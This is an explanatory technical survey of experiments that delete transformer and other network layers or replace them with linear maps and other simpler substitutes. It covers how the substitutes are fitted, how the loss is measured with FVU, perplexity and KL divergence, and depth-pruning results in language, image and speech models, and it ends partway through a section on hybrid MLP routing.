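# Replacing the layers of trained neural networks with simpler substitutes

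## What layer replacement is and how success is measured

In a layer replacement experiment, researchers remove one or more layers from a trained neural network, put something simpler or nothing in their place, and measure how well the altered network still works. Engineers do this to make networks smaller or faster. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, do it because if a simple component can do a layer's job, perhaps the job was simple, and the substitute may be easier to study than the original. How strongly a result supports the conclusion that the job was simple depends on the kind of substitute, how it is fitted and how success is measured, and papers differ on all three.

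Most recent experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every position in the text a transformer keeps a running vector of d numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768; in GPT-2 Medium it is 1,024. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector that the model looks up for that token) and the outputs of all the layers so far:

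x_L = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_{L−1})

Each term comes from one block, the repeated unit of the network, so a single block performs the update

x → x + f(x)

Because of this addition, the vector x still reaches the next block unchanged if a researcher deletes f. In a chain of layers without the addition, the same deletion would leave the next layer with no input.

A block has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that most models still follow:

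Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for attention. The network multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies every context token's vector by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value. Each context token's score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In a language model, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and later tokens don't affect the output. Several of these computations, called "heads", run in parallel.

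The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector from d numbers to 4d, the activation function σ transforms each number nonlinearly, and W₂ reduces the result back to d numbers. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) points out that without σ, the two matrices would multiply into one and the whole MLP would be a single linear map, so anything more an MLP can do depends on σ.

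GPT-2 first adds the attention output to the residual stream, and the MLP then takes the sum as its input. The f(x) in the short formula covers both steps. "Layer" usually means the whole block, though researchers also speak of an attention layer or an MLP layer.

### What goes into the gap

The simplest substitute removes the block's update, so x passes through unchanged. The next simplest is a constant, usually the layer's average output, which is added to the stream for every input. A linear map Wx + b responds to the input, but its output always changes in fixed proportion to changes in the input. After that come smaller networks with their own activation function, and components of a different architecture. At the far end are networks much wider than the original in which only a few units are active at a time. These include the transcoders that interpretability researchers train to replace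 MLPs.

In GPT-2 Medium, d = 1,024, so the matrices W₁ and W₂ of one MLP each contain 4d² = 4,194,304 numbers. The offsets b₁ and b₂ add 4d and d more, for a total of 8d² + 5d = 8,393,728 parameters. A linear map needs d² + d = 1,049,600, about an eighth as many. The sparse network in the last row has 32,768 hidden units, a number chosen for illustration.

| In place of one MLP, d = 1,024 | Formula | Parameters |
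|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | c | 1,024 |
| A linear map | Wx + b | 1,049,600 |
| A two-layer network with d hidden units | W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ | 2,099,200 |
| The original MLP, 4d hidden units | W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ | 8,393,728 |
| A wide sparse network, 32d hidden units | same form, few units active | 67,142,656 |

The substitute in the last row is eight times the size of the component it replaces, so a simpler substitute is not always smaller. A smaller network is not always faster, either. *QTALE* (Noh, Choi and Kim, 2026) contrasts two ways to make a language model more efficient. Skipping layers token by token roughly halves the arithmetic but saves no memory, because every layer must stay available for the tokens that use it. Storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the model up to fourfold but leaves the number of operations unchanged. Balogh also tests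 a hybrid in which a small classifier sends each position to either the full MLP or a linear substitute. In GPT-2 Medium, about 40 percent of positions took the linear route, which by Balogh's figures saved 21 percent of the network's arithmetic. The network grows slightly because it stores both versions.

Readability is a separate matter. A linear map is easy to reason about because its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each input, but nobody can tell what a million weights are for by looking at them. The wide sparse network is bigger and slower than the MLP, but researchers build it because they hope each of its units will respond to something they can name.

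With attention, "a linear substitute" can mean at least three things, and success with one is not evidence about the others. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) replaces the attention part with a single matrix that acts on each position separately, so positions can no longer exchange information in the affected layers. *Composing Linear Layers from Irreducibles* (2025) keeps that exchange and replaces only the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) uses "linear attention", which drops the softmax but still multiplies queries, keys and values together, so it is not a linear function of its input despite its name.

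### Fitting the substitute

A constant is just an average. Anything more elaborate needs fitting, and the most direct method is least squares on recorded activations. The researcher runs text through the intact network, stores the layer's input xᵢ and output yᵢ at each token, and solves for the W and b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²

For a linear map, this problem has an exact solution that needs no training loop. Balogh used 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per layer and added a small penalty on large weights to keep the calculation stable. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) solved a similar problem for a run of consecutive blocks, then multiplied the resulting matrix into the last weight matrix of the MLP just before those blocks, so the substitute adds no parameters.

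The second method also fits the substitute to the layer's own outputs, but it uses gradient descent, which makes many small corrections. It works for any substitute and any measure of error, including those with no exact solution. Shopkhoev and colleagues needed it when they switched from squared error to cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. However, training may stop too early, and a badly fitted linear map looks just like evidence that the layer is not linear. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) reports this problem with the MLP in GPT-2's second block. The exact solution accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the MLP's output, while a linear layer trained by gradient descent had reached only 25 percent after 3,000 steps and would have needed about 50,000 to catch up. Training was slow because the activations vary far more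 in some directions than in others, and gradient descent makes slow progress along the directions with little variation. When a trained substitute fails, researchers should therefore check the training first.

Both methods treat the layer in isolation, and squared error weights all errors of the same size equally, regardless of how they affect the network's final output. The third method trains the substitute in place, on the output of the whole network. The target can be the true next token or the original network's predicted probabilities (a form of distillation). Researchers often train the rest of the network as well, which they call healing.

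Whipp applied the word to a narrower procedure that trains only the swapped-in layer, which can make a substitute look better than it is. Before training, the linear substitute for GPT-2's second MLP raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) by 0.77. After 200 training steps on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 6.92 points below that of the untouched GPT-2. It fell because GPT-2 had never trained on Wikipedia, and the substitute was picking up the style of the test material. When Whipp gave the original MLP the same 200 steps, perplexity fell by 20.70 points, so with equal training the linear map was almost 14 points worse.

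### Measuring what was lost

The usual local measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. With ŷ for the substitute's output and ȳ for the layer's average output,

FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect substitute has an FVU of 0, and the constant ȳ has an FVU of exactly 1. Zero ablation, which sets the layer's output to zero, scores 1 or higher because it also misses the average. These reference points make FVU interpretable, and they depend on whether y is the update f(x) or the whole sum x + f(x). Many papers instead report R², which is 1 − FVU.

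Suppose that a block adds an update at right angles to its input and one tenth as long. If the input has length 1, the output has length √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.005, and the cosine similarity between input and output is 1/1.005 ≈ 0.995. Skipping the block omits the whole update, so the squared error is 100 percent of the update's squared length. The same error is only about 1 percent of the output's squared length, which makes skipping look like an excellent substitute when error is measured on the output.

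By the same arithmetic, a similarity of 0.995 between a block's input and output does not establish that the block can be deleted with little effect on the final prediction. Noh and colleagues make the common argument that deletion has little effect when the two are sufficiently similar, which may often be true. But Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a space with many separate directions, in which a single attention head may take its input from only 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. If a later head depends on the direction of the block's small update and ignores the direction of x, skipping the block removes that head's entire input. Similarity does seem to work for ranking layers. Shopkhoev and colleagues cut the run of blocks with the smallest cosine distance across it, and an exhaustive search confirmed that this choice was optimal or close to it. But a ranking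 only identifies the least harmful cut, and the harm still has to be measured at the network's final output.

FVU does not reliably predict the result of that measurement. In the first block of llama-160m, a small language model, Whipp's best linear map for the MLP had an FVU of 0.04 but raised perplexity by 76 points. A slightly richer substitute improved the explained variance by only 0.002 but reduced the perplexity increase to 43 points. In GPT-2's first block, the fit was far worse, with an FVU of 0.21, but perplexity rose by only 2.6 points. The output coordinates that vary most also dominate the sum in the FVU formula. For the MLP in GPT-2's third block, the linear map has an FVU of 0.004, yet it explains only 16 percent of the variance in the median coordinate.

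The most common measure for the whole network is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Some papers report the change in points and others in percent. In Whipp's tests, GPT-2 started at 64.25, so the linear map's rise of 0.77 points is about 1.2 percent. That small rise doesn't show how useful the map is, because Whipp compares it only with richer substitutes and not with deleting the MLP. If deletion had raised perplexity by 1 point, the map would have achieved very little.

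KL divergence compares the altered network with the original rather than with the text. If the original gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered network gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. It has no upper limit or natural scale, so a value of 0.1 means little without the value for skipping the layer as a comparison. *Copy Suppression* (2023) notes that changing the probability of a very unlikely token barely affects KL. Suppose the token that actually comes next had a probability of 0.001, and the substitution lowers it to 0.0001. The loss at that position rises by 2.3, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0014 if the other tokens keep their proportions.

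*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains the choice between these two measures. Closeness to the original's predictions shows how much a component matters for what the network does, and no altered network can score higher than the original on this measure. An altered network can score higher on closeness to the true labels, which shows how much the component matters for doing the task well. The retrained substitute in Whipp's experiment did so.

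Task accuracy is the share of questions that the altered network gets right, while fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Two networks can each score 70 percent on a test and agree on only 40 percent of the questions, if they never miss the same question. Fidelity is the better measure for studying what a layer does, because a substitute that corrects the original network's mistakes has not reproduced the layer.

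Accuracy also has a floor, because guessing gets some answers right. Shopkhoev and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, on CMNLI, a Chinese reasoning test with three possible answers. The model scored 33.0 percent both intact and with a quarter of it removed. Guessing would score about the same, so the intact model had no skill on this test for the cut to preserve. Accuracy and perplexity can also move in opposite directions. In the same work, a penalty on the size of the fitted matrix raised benchmark accuracy but made perplexity worse. Fidelity also needs a baseline. If a network with the layer skipped already agrees with the original on 95 percent of answers, a substitute that reaches 96 percent has added only one percentage point.

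The baseline can be too weak. A common score is the share of the loss recovered, (L_zero − L_substitute) / (L_zero − L_original), where L_zero is the loss under zero ablation. This is reasonable for one MLP, because zeroing its output is the same as skipping it. But zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the network has computed up to that point, which makes it too weak a baseline. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a wide sparse network with 16 million units that reconstructs GPT-4's residual stream at one layer. The reconstruction scored 98.2 percent, yet with it in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

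All of these measures compare outputs on a sample of inputs. Another check measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For example, the layer f(a, b) = (ab, a + 3b) has a Jacobian with rows (b, a) and (1, 3). At a = 2, b = 2, the first row is (2, 2), so raising either input by 0.01 raises the first output by about 0.02. The first row changes with the input, whereas a linear map with matrix W has the Jacobian W at every input.

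Now let the substitute be g(a, b) = (a², a + 3b), and suppose a and b are equal in all the recorded data. The two functions then agree on every recorded input, so FVU and the KL divergence are both zero. But at (2, 2) the first row of the substitute's Jacobian is (4, 0), so its first output responds twice as strongly to a as the layer's does, and not at all to b. Output measures cannot detect this difference on such data, but it matters for mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether a substitute reaches the layer's outputs by the same computation.

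## Experiments that remove layers and put nothing in their place

Deleting layers requires no fitting, so it is the baseline that every fitted substitute has to beat. In *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the blocks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, and tested it with and without a fitted linear patch in each gap. With nothing in the gaps, the model averaged 57.18 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 71.03 for the intact model. The patches raised the average to 61.62, a gain of only 4.44 points.

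### Choosing which blocks to delete

Engineers call the deletion of whole blocks "depth pruning", and they usually choose the blocks that change their input least. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score for this, which they named block influence:

BIᵢ = 1 − average of (xᵢ · xᵢ₊₁) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁‖)

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters block i at one position in a text, xᵢ₊₁ is the vector that leaves it, and the average is over positions and texts. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A block scores 0 if its output points in the same direction as its input, and 1 if the two are at right angles.

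To prune a model, the researcher runs it on unlabelled calibration text and records the vectors between blocks. Men and colleagues used PG19, a collection of books. The researcher then computes the scores, deletes the lowest-scoring blocks, connects the remaining ones and tests the result. Some researchers heal the model before testing it.

Deep blocks tend to get low scores for a reason that has nothing to do with what the model has learned. In most current language models, each block rescales its input to a standard size before using it, a design called pre-norm. The blocks' updates therefore stay about the same size, while the residual stream gets longer as the updates add up. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained network the length of the stream grows in proportion to the square root of the number of blocks. Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the stream,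 which has length √L after L updates. The cosine similarity across the next block is then

√L / √(L + 1)

This is 0.71 for L = 1 and 0.98 for L = 30, so block influence falls from 0.29 to 0.02 even though every block adds an update of the same size. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) extends the comparison from neighbouring blocks to blocks at any distance. It too uses a null baseline to argue that the redundancy comes from the architecture rather than a fault in training. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a block does little.

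### Resetting layers in image networks

An older experiment removed only what a layer had learned. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and saved each layer's initial random weights. They then reset one layer of the trained network to those weights and tested the network without retraining. In a second version, they gave the layer new random weights instead. They called a layer "ambient" if the change made almost no difference and "critical" if it did serious harm.

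In a small network with three hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its initial weights was very damaging, but resetting any later layer did little harm. Giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. So the network needed the later layers, even though it could do without what they had learned. They passed information on through a particular random transformation, and the rest of the network had adapted to it during training.

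Residual networks, which add each block's output to its input as transformers do, behaved differently. Most blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated fresh random weights, perhaps because the unchanged input dominates the sum. Earlier work had found that deleting such blocks did little harm. The difficulty of the task also mattered. In ResNet50, a residual network, resetting one block raised the average error from 8.40 to 9.77 percent on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from 34.74 to 38.54 percent on ImageNet, a much harder set.

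The network could spare certain layers one at a time, but not all of them together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers of the deeper ResNet152 at once, it performed poorly, though with a different grouping they could reset about half the layers with much less harm. They also trained a network from the start with only the first block of each stage, leaving out the blocks they had reset one by one. On ImageNet, resetting one block of ResNet152 raised the error by an average of 0.68 points, from 31.74 to 32.42 percent. The network trained without any of those blocks had an error of 41.50 percent, almost 10 points worse than the full ResNet152.

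### Deleting blocks from language models

Men and colleagues deleted about a quarter of the parameters from four language models without retraining them. In Llama 2 7B, they removed nine of the 32 blocks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a passage, and in XSum it writes a summary.

| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
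|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.39 → 43.96 | 71.26 → 53.02 | 19.40 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.00 → 54.69 | 74.78 → 66.64 | 23.45 → 17.59 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 53.87 → 45.77 | 67.56 → 56.96 | 20.82 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 59.50 → 52.11 | 71.10 → 60.55 | 25.02 → 15.14 |

Across 13 tests, the pruned Llama 2 7B kept 86 percent of the original's average score. This figure overstates how much ability the model kept, because it includes points that guessing would score. On HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25 percent, the pruned model kept 74 percent of the original score but only 61 percent of the original's margin above guessing. Men and colleagues also report that Mamba-2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer, kept 90 percent of its average score after a 25 percent cut, but the intact model scored only 26.29 on MMLU, barely above guessing.

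Perplexity shows much more damage from deleting layers than MMLU does. In a version of Llama 2 7B with compressed weights, deleting nine blocks barely changed the MMLU score, from 43.17 to 43.35, but raised perplexity about fivefold, from 8.03 to 40.78.

The last block is an exception to the rule that deep blocks are easy to delete. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention part had almost no effect (7.65), while removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the final step that turns the residual stream into token probabilities.

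Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, made larger cuts and healed the models afterwards. They removed one run of consecutive blocks at a time. For a run of n blocks starting at block ℓ, they measured the angle between the vectors on either side of it at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) arccos( x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n} / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+n}‖) )

They cut the run with the smallest angle because the block after the gap receives x_ℓ instead of the x_{ℓ+n} it was trained on, and the mismatch is small if the two vectors are close. They also expected early deletions to do more harm, since more blocks come after the gap and each one passes the disturbance on.

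The seven models had between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters and between 32 and 80 blocks. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more blocks were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after about 45 to 55 percent of the blocks were removed in the Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly, but it helped next-token prediction a great deal. Without healing, the prediction loss jumped towards the level of random guessing at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed, whereas with healing it rose slowly and smoothly, even where MMLU accuracy fell to chance.

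Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, deleting the deepest blocks except the last one. Before healing, this worked much worse than the method based on angles, but afterwards the two were nearly equal. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model new knowledge. The small amount of training supports this conclusion, since they used at most 328 million tokens, less than 0.02 percent of the more than 2 trillion on which Meta had trained Llama 2. But because healing changes the remaining weights, the result no longer shows what the original network could do without the deleted blocks.

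### A speech model with two groups of layers

Deletion also works in speech recognition, though mainly for early layers. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, Technical University of Denmark, 2025) studied two sizes each of wav2vec2 and wavLM, transformers with 12 or 24 layers that other researchers had trained on recorded speech. The versions used were fine-tuned to recognise which of 35 words a speaker had said. The intact models scored between 97 and 99 percent on this task.

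The team compared the output vectors of every pair of layers. The first two thirds to three quarters of the layers had outputs similar to one another, and so did the last four or five. The team deleted layers in order of block influence, or of a related score that compares each recording's nearest neighbours before and after a layer. Without retraining, the models kept 95 percent of their accuracy after losing 25 to 42 percent of their layers. The paper's conclusion gives a different range, 15 to 45 percent.

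They also deleted layers in order, from the front (sparing the first) or from the back. Accuracy collapsed once all of either group was gone, except in the large wavLM model, where it fell after only half of the first group was deleted. A natural explanation is that the remaining layers in a group can compensate for the deleted ones. But the similarity measures compare the layers' outputs, not what the layers do. The task is also narrow. Picking one of 35 words may require much less than these models learned from general speech, so the same deletions could be far more damaging in, say, full transcription.

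### Newer models and better choices of blocks

Papers from 2026 apply these methods to newer language models, and the results are noticeably worse. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors entering every pair of blocks. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, mostly nearby blocks had similar inputs, while in Qwen models the similarity extended across much more of the network. They therefore sorted each model's blocks into groups with similar inputs, deleted one block from each group, and then made the remaining deletions in whichever group still had the most similarity. They always kept the first and last blocks. The table gives perplexity averaged over three collections of text, with no healing.

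| Model | Blocks deleted | Intact | Chosen by block influence | Chosen by groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 8.50 | 67.21 | 41.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 32 | 8.50 | 2,000 or more | 151.91 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 14.34 | 30.02 | 24.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 13.69 | 262.67 | 27.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 12.14 | 276.50 | 37.44 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 of 40 | 13.85 | 357.93 | 50.86 |

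Choosing by groups is better in every row, but even its best result is a rise of more than 70 percent. Yun and colleagues note that two highly similar layers do not necessarily perform the same function.

Deleting blocks also lowers accuracy. *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy* (Yun and Lim, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on nine sets of questions with fixed answers, on which guessing would average about 36 percent. The intact model averaged 67.71 percent. With eight of its 32 blocks deleted, it averaged 54.33 percent when the groups method chose the blocks and 42.11 percent when block influence did. On HellaSwag, deleting the blocks chosen by block influence lowered the model's score from 78.89 to 30.89 percent, whereas Llama 2 7B had still scored 53.02 percent after losing nine blocks. Gromov and colleagues had suggested that models with more training for their size might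 have less redundancy. That would fit this pattern, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of the amount of training.

Yun and Lim's own method compares the weight matrices through which the blocks write to the residual stream, without running the model. It did almost as well as the groups method, averaging 57.41 percent against 57.93 percent over six settings. Deleting a quarter of the blocks cut running time by 21 to 25 percent and peak memory by 21 to 22 percent.

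No method of choosing which blocks to remove is best for every model. Bahri and colleagues compared six methods, each removing 25 percent of the blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting average scores ranged from 36.00 to 61.17 percent. Deleting the blocks whose removal raised perplexity least gave the best result in that model but the worst in Qwen1.5-7B, 35.89 percent, where selecting by block influence gave the best, 52.06 percent. When one quarter of a model's blocks is hard to remove, a different quarter may be much easier, so one failed deletion is little evidence of how much redundancy the model has.

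### Exam questions, mathematics and writing

Most of these scores come from multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Long answers are harder because the model has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps and deleting layers lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 97 percent. Accuracy on single steps would fall by two percentage points, but the share of fully correct calculations would fall from 82 to 54 percent.

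Within the same model, removing blocks can harm some tasks much sooner than others. Llama 2 70B kept its MMLU score until Gromov and colleagues had removed more than 40 percent of its blocks, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, began to fall with the first cuts. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single block could sharply lower scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test. The blocks whose removal did this were in different places in Qwen and Mistral models and also varied with the task. Scores on XSum, a summarisation test, stayed largely stable when one block was removed, but the 7B models that Men and colleagues tested lost almost all their XSum score when about a quarter of their parameters were removed.

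Men and colleagues suspect that pruned models do worse on writing tasks because errors accumulate. Gromov and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of cuts, as it had without the written reasoning, whereas it should have fallen early if long output were the problem. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge. The evidence is limited because writing out the reasoning lowered even the intact model's accuracy from about 69 to 43 percent. If the written steps weren't helping, errors in them might not lower accuracy much.

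HellaSwag doesn't fit a simple division between choosing answers and writing them either. It is a multiple-choice test, but scores on it fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues began deleting blocks. This may be because it tests reasoning, as they classify it, or because choosing the most likely ending to a passage is close to ordinary next-token prediction, which deletion also harms from the start. In either case, a flat MMLU curve isn't enough to show that a deletion is harmless. The nine question sets that Yun and Lim used include no mathematics or writing, so the losses they found may understate the damage.

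### Pruned models against small models trained from scratch

A pruned model may perform well because of what it keeps from the large model, or because a model of its size is good enough for the tests. To distinguish these explanations, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B from scratch on 200 billion tokens. They then deleted 16 consecutive blocks out of 32, choosing the group whose removal raised the prediction loss least, and retrained the remaining model on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained the same 16-block architecture from random weights.

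| 16-block model | Training tokens | Average accuracy, eight tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 50 billion | 60.7% | 10.77 |
| Pruned, then retrained | 200 billion before pruning, 50 billion after | 64.4% | 9.41 |
| From random weights | 250 billion | 66.2% | 9.01 |

For someone who already has the large model, pruning is the better use of 50 billion tokens. But a small model trained on all 250 billion tokens outperforms the pruned one and takes less computation to train. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The pruned model had 8 billion parameters instead of 4.5 billion for 200 billion of its tokens, so the small model took about 62 percent as much computation.

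The advantage of pruning over training from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens also shrank with larger cuts and nearly vanished when only two blocks remained. It held up better when Xu and colleagues zeroed individual weights and kept all 32 blocks. Their most accurate model with half the weights zeroed scored 68.1 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for a counterpart trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens. So pruning can preserve something from the large model that additional training doesn't easily replace, but removing whole blocks loses most of the benefit.

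Xu and colleagues retrained on about 150 times as many tokens as Gromov and colleagues used for healing. After that much training, a 16-block network can do well even if it starts from random weights, so a good score is hardly evidence that the 16 deleted blocks were unimportant.

### Why a layer that can be deleted may still do something

A block can do useful work in the intact network even if deleting it doesn't change the final answer. Suppose two blocks each add the same signal to the residual stream, and a later block needs only one copy. A researcher who deletes them one at a time would see no change and mark both as unnecessary, but deleting both removes the signal. Later layers can also make up for a deleted block by changing their own output, which researchers call self-repair.

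A block may also do a small part of a job that many blocks share. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skips one layer at a time and measures the effect on all later layers. In the second half of the network, the layers' computations depended very little on one another, yet nearly all layers seemed to matter for predicting the next token. The paper also fits linear maps from each layer of a shallow model to each layer of a deeper one trained independently. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. On this account, removing a late block does little harm because the block makes only a small adjustment to the prediction and few later blocks depend on it.

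A successful deletion therefore shows that the network tolerates losing those blocks on the inputs tested and by the measure used, but it cannot show that the blocks do nothing. For example, a deletion that barely changed Llama 2 7B's MMLU score removed almost all of its ability to write summaries.

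## Replacing layers with linear maps and other fitted formulas

Replacing a layer with a linear map may reduce accuracy only slightly, even when deleting the layer reduces it greatly. In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) deleted a middle block from DINO-B, an image model with 12 blocks, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.52 to 28.84 percent. When they replaced the block with a fitted linear map instead, accuracy was 73.01 percent.

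### Fitting a linear map to an MLP

Balogh fits each linear substitute with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. From the MLP's recorded inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, it finds the matrix W and offset b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

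b = ȳ − Wx̄

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and output. The map therefore always sends the average input to the average output, and subtracting the averages from the data removes b from the problem. With x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ and ỹᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ, setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W = (Σᵢ ỹᵢx̃ᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ x̃ᵢx̃ᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The first factor measures how each output varies with each input. The second corrects for inputs that vary together, so that W doesn't count the same influence twice.

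The penalty is needed because an MLP's inputs hardly vary in some directions. Balogh puts the ratio between the largest and smallest spread at 10 million to 100 million. Without a penalty, a chance fluctuation along an almost constant direction could produce an enormous weight. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along each direction by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the total squared variation along that direction. With Balogh's λ of 0.01, this factor is 0.9999 for s² = 100 and 0.5 for s² = 0.01.

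The quality of the fit depends on the inputs as well as the layer. For example, a layer might only apply ReLU, an activation function that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. It maps the inputs −1, 0 and 1 to 0, 0 and 1. The best line, fitted with no penalty, is x/2 + 1/3, which leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the same layer is exactly linear. A hidden unit in a real MLP is also close to linear if its input mostly stays on one side of the bend. Balogh gives this as one reason why linear maps do well in language models. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that is close to x above 1 and close to 0 below −3.

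### The cost in six language models

Balogh's single-author preprint covers two sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Balogh replaced the MLP of one block at a time, left the rest of the model unchanged and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text not used in the fit.

| Model | Blocks tested | Perplexity, intact | Cheapest replacement | Dearest replacement |
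|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 34.8 | +1.6% (9th) | +12.3% (24th) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 30.6 | +0.38% (6th) | +3.7% (32nd) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 45.1 | +8.6% (6th) | +117.9% (3rd) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 29.5 | +3.1% (13th) | +28.6% (7th) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 23.2 | +7.4% (7th) | +31.7% (3rd) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 17.7 | +1.9% (11th) | +513.2% (1st) |

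Replacing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large with a linear map raises perplexity by less than 4 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first MLP raises perplexity from 17.7 to about 109, while replacing any one of the 8th to 16th raises it by less than 4 percent. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers with increases this small, but the table contradicts this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, where the smallest increases are 8.6 and 7.4 percent. Balogh tested only five or six blocks in those models, so other blocks may have smaller increases. The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out the first block, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace.

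Replacement typically degrades larger Pythia models less, but for the first block the degradation rises from 16.9 percent in the smallest model to 513.2 percent in the largest. Balogh suspects that the order of operations inside the block is responsible. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 runs attention first, so Pythia's MLP may have to do more by itself. None of the experiments isolates this difference, and the two families also encode token positions differently and were trained on different text.

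Like Whipp's figures, these results include no comparison with deleting the same MLPs, so a small drop in performance may only mean that the replaced MLP contributed little to the network.

### Choosing between the MLP and the map

Averages can hide a few positions where the map does badly. Balogh compared the prediction loss with the map and with the MLP at each position. In the 13th block of GPT-2 Medium, the median difference was only 0.003, but at one position in twenty it was 0.45 or more. This is why Balogh's hybrid uses the map most of the time and keeps the MLP for the hard cases:

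output = Wx + b if g(x) > 0.5, otherwise MLP(x)

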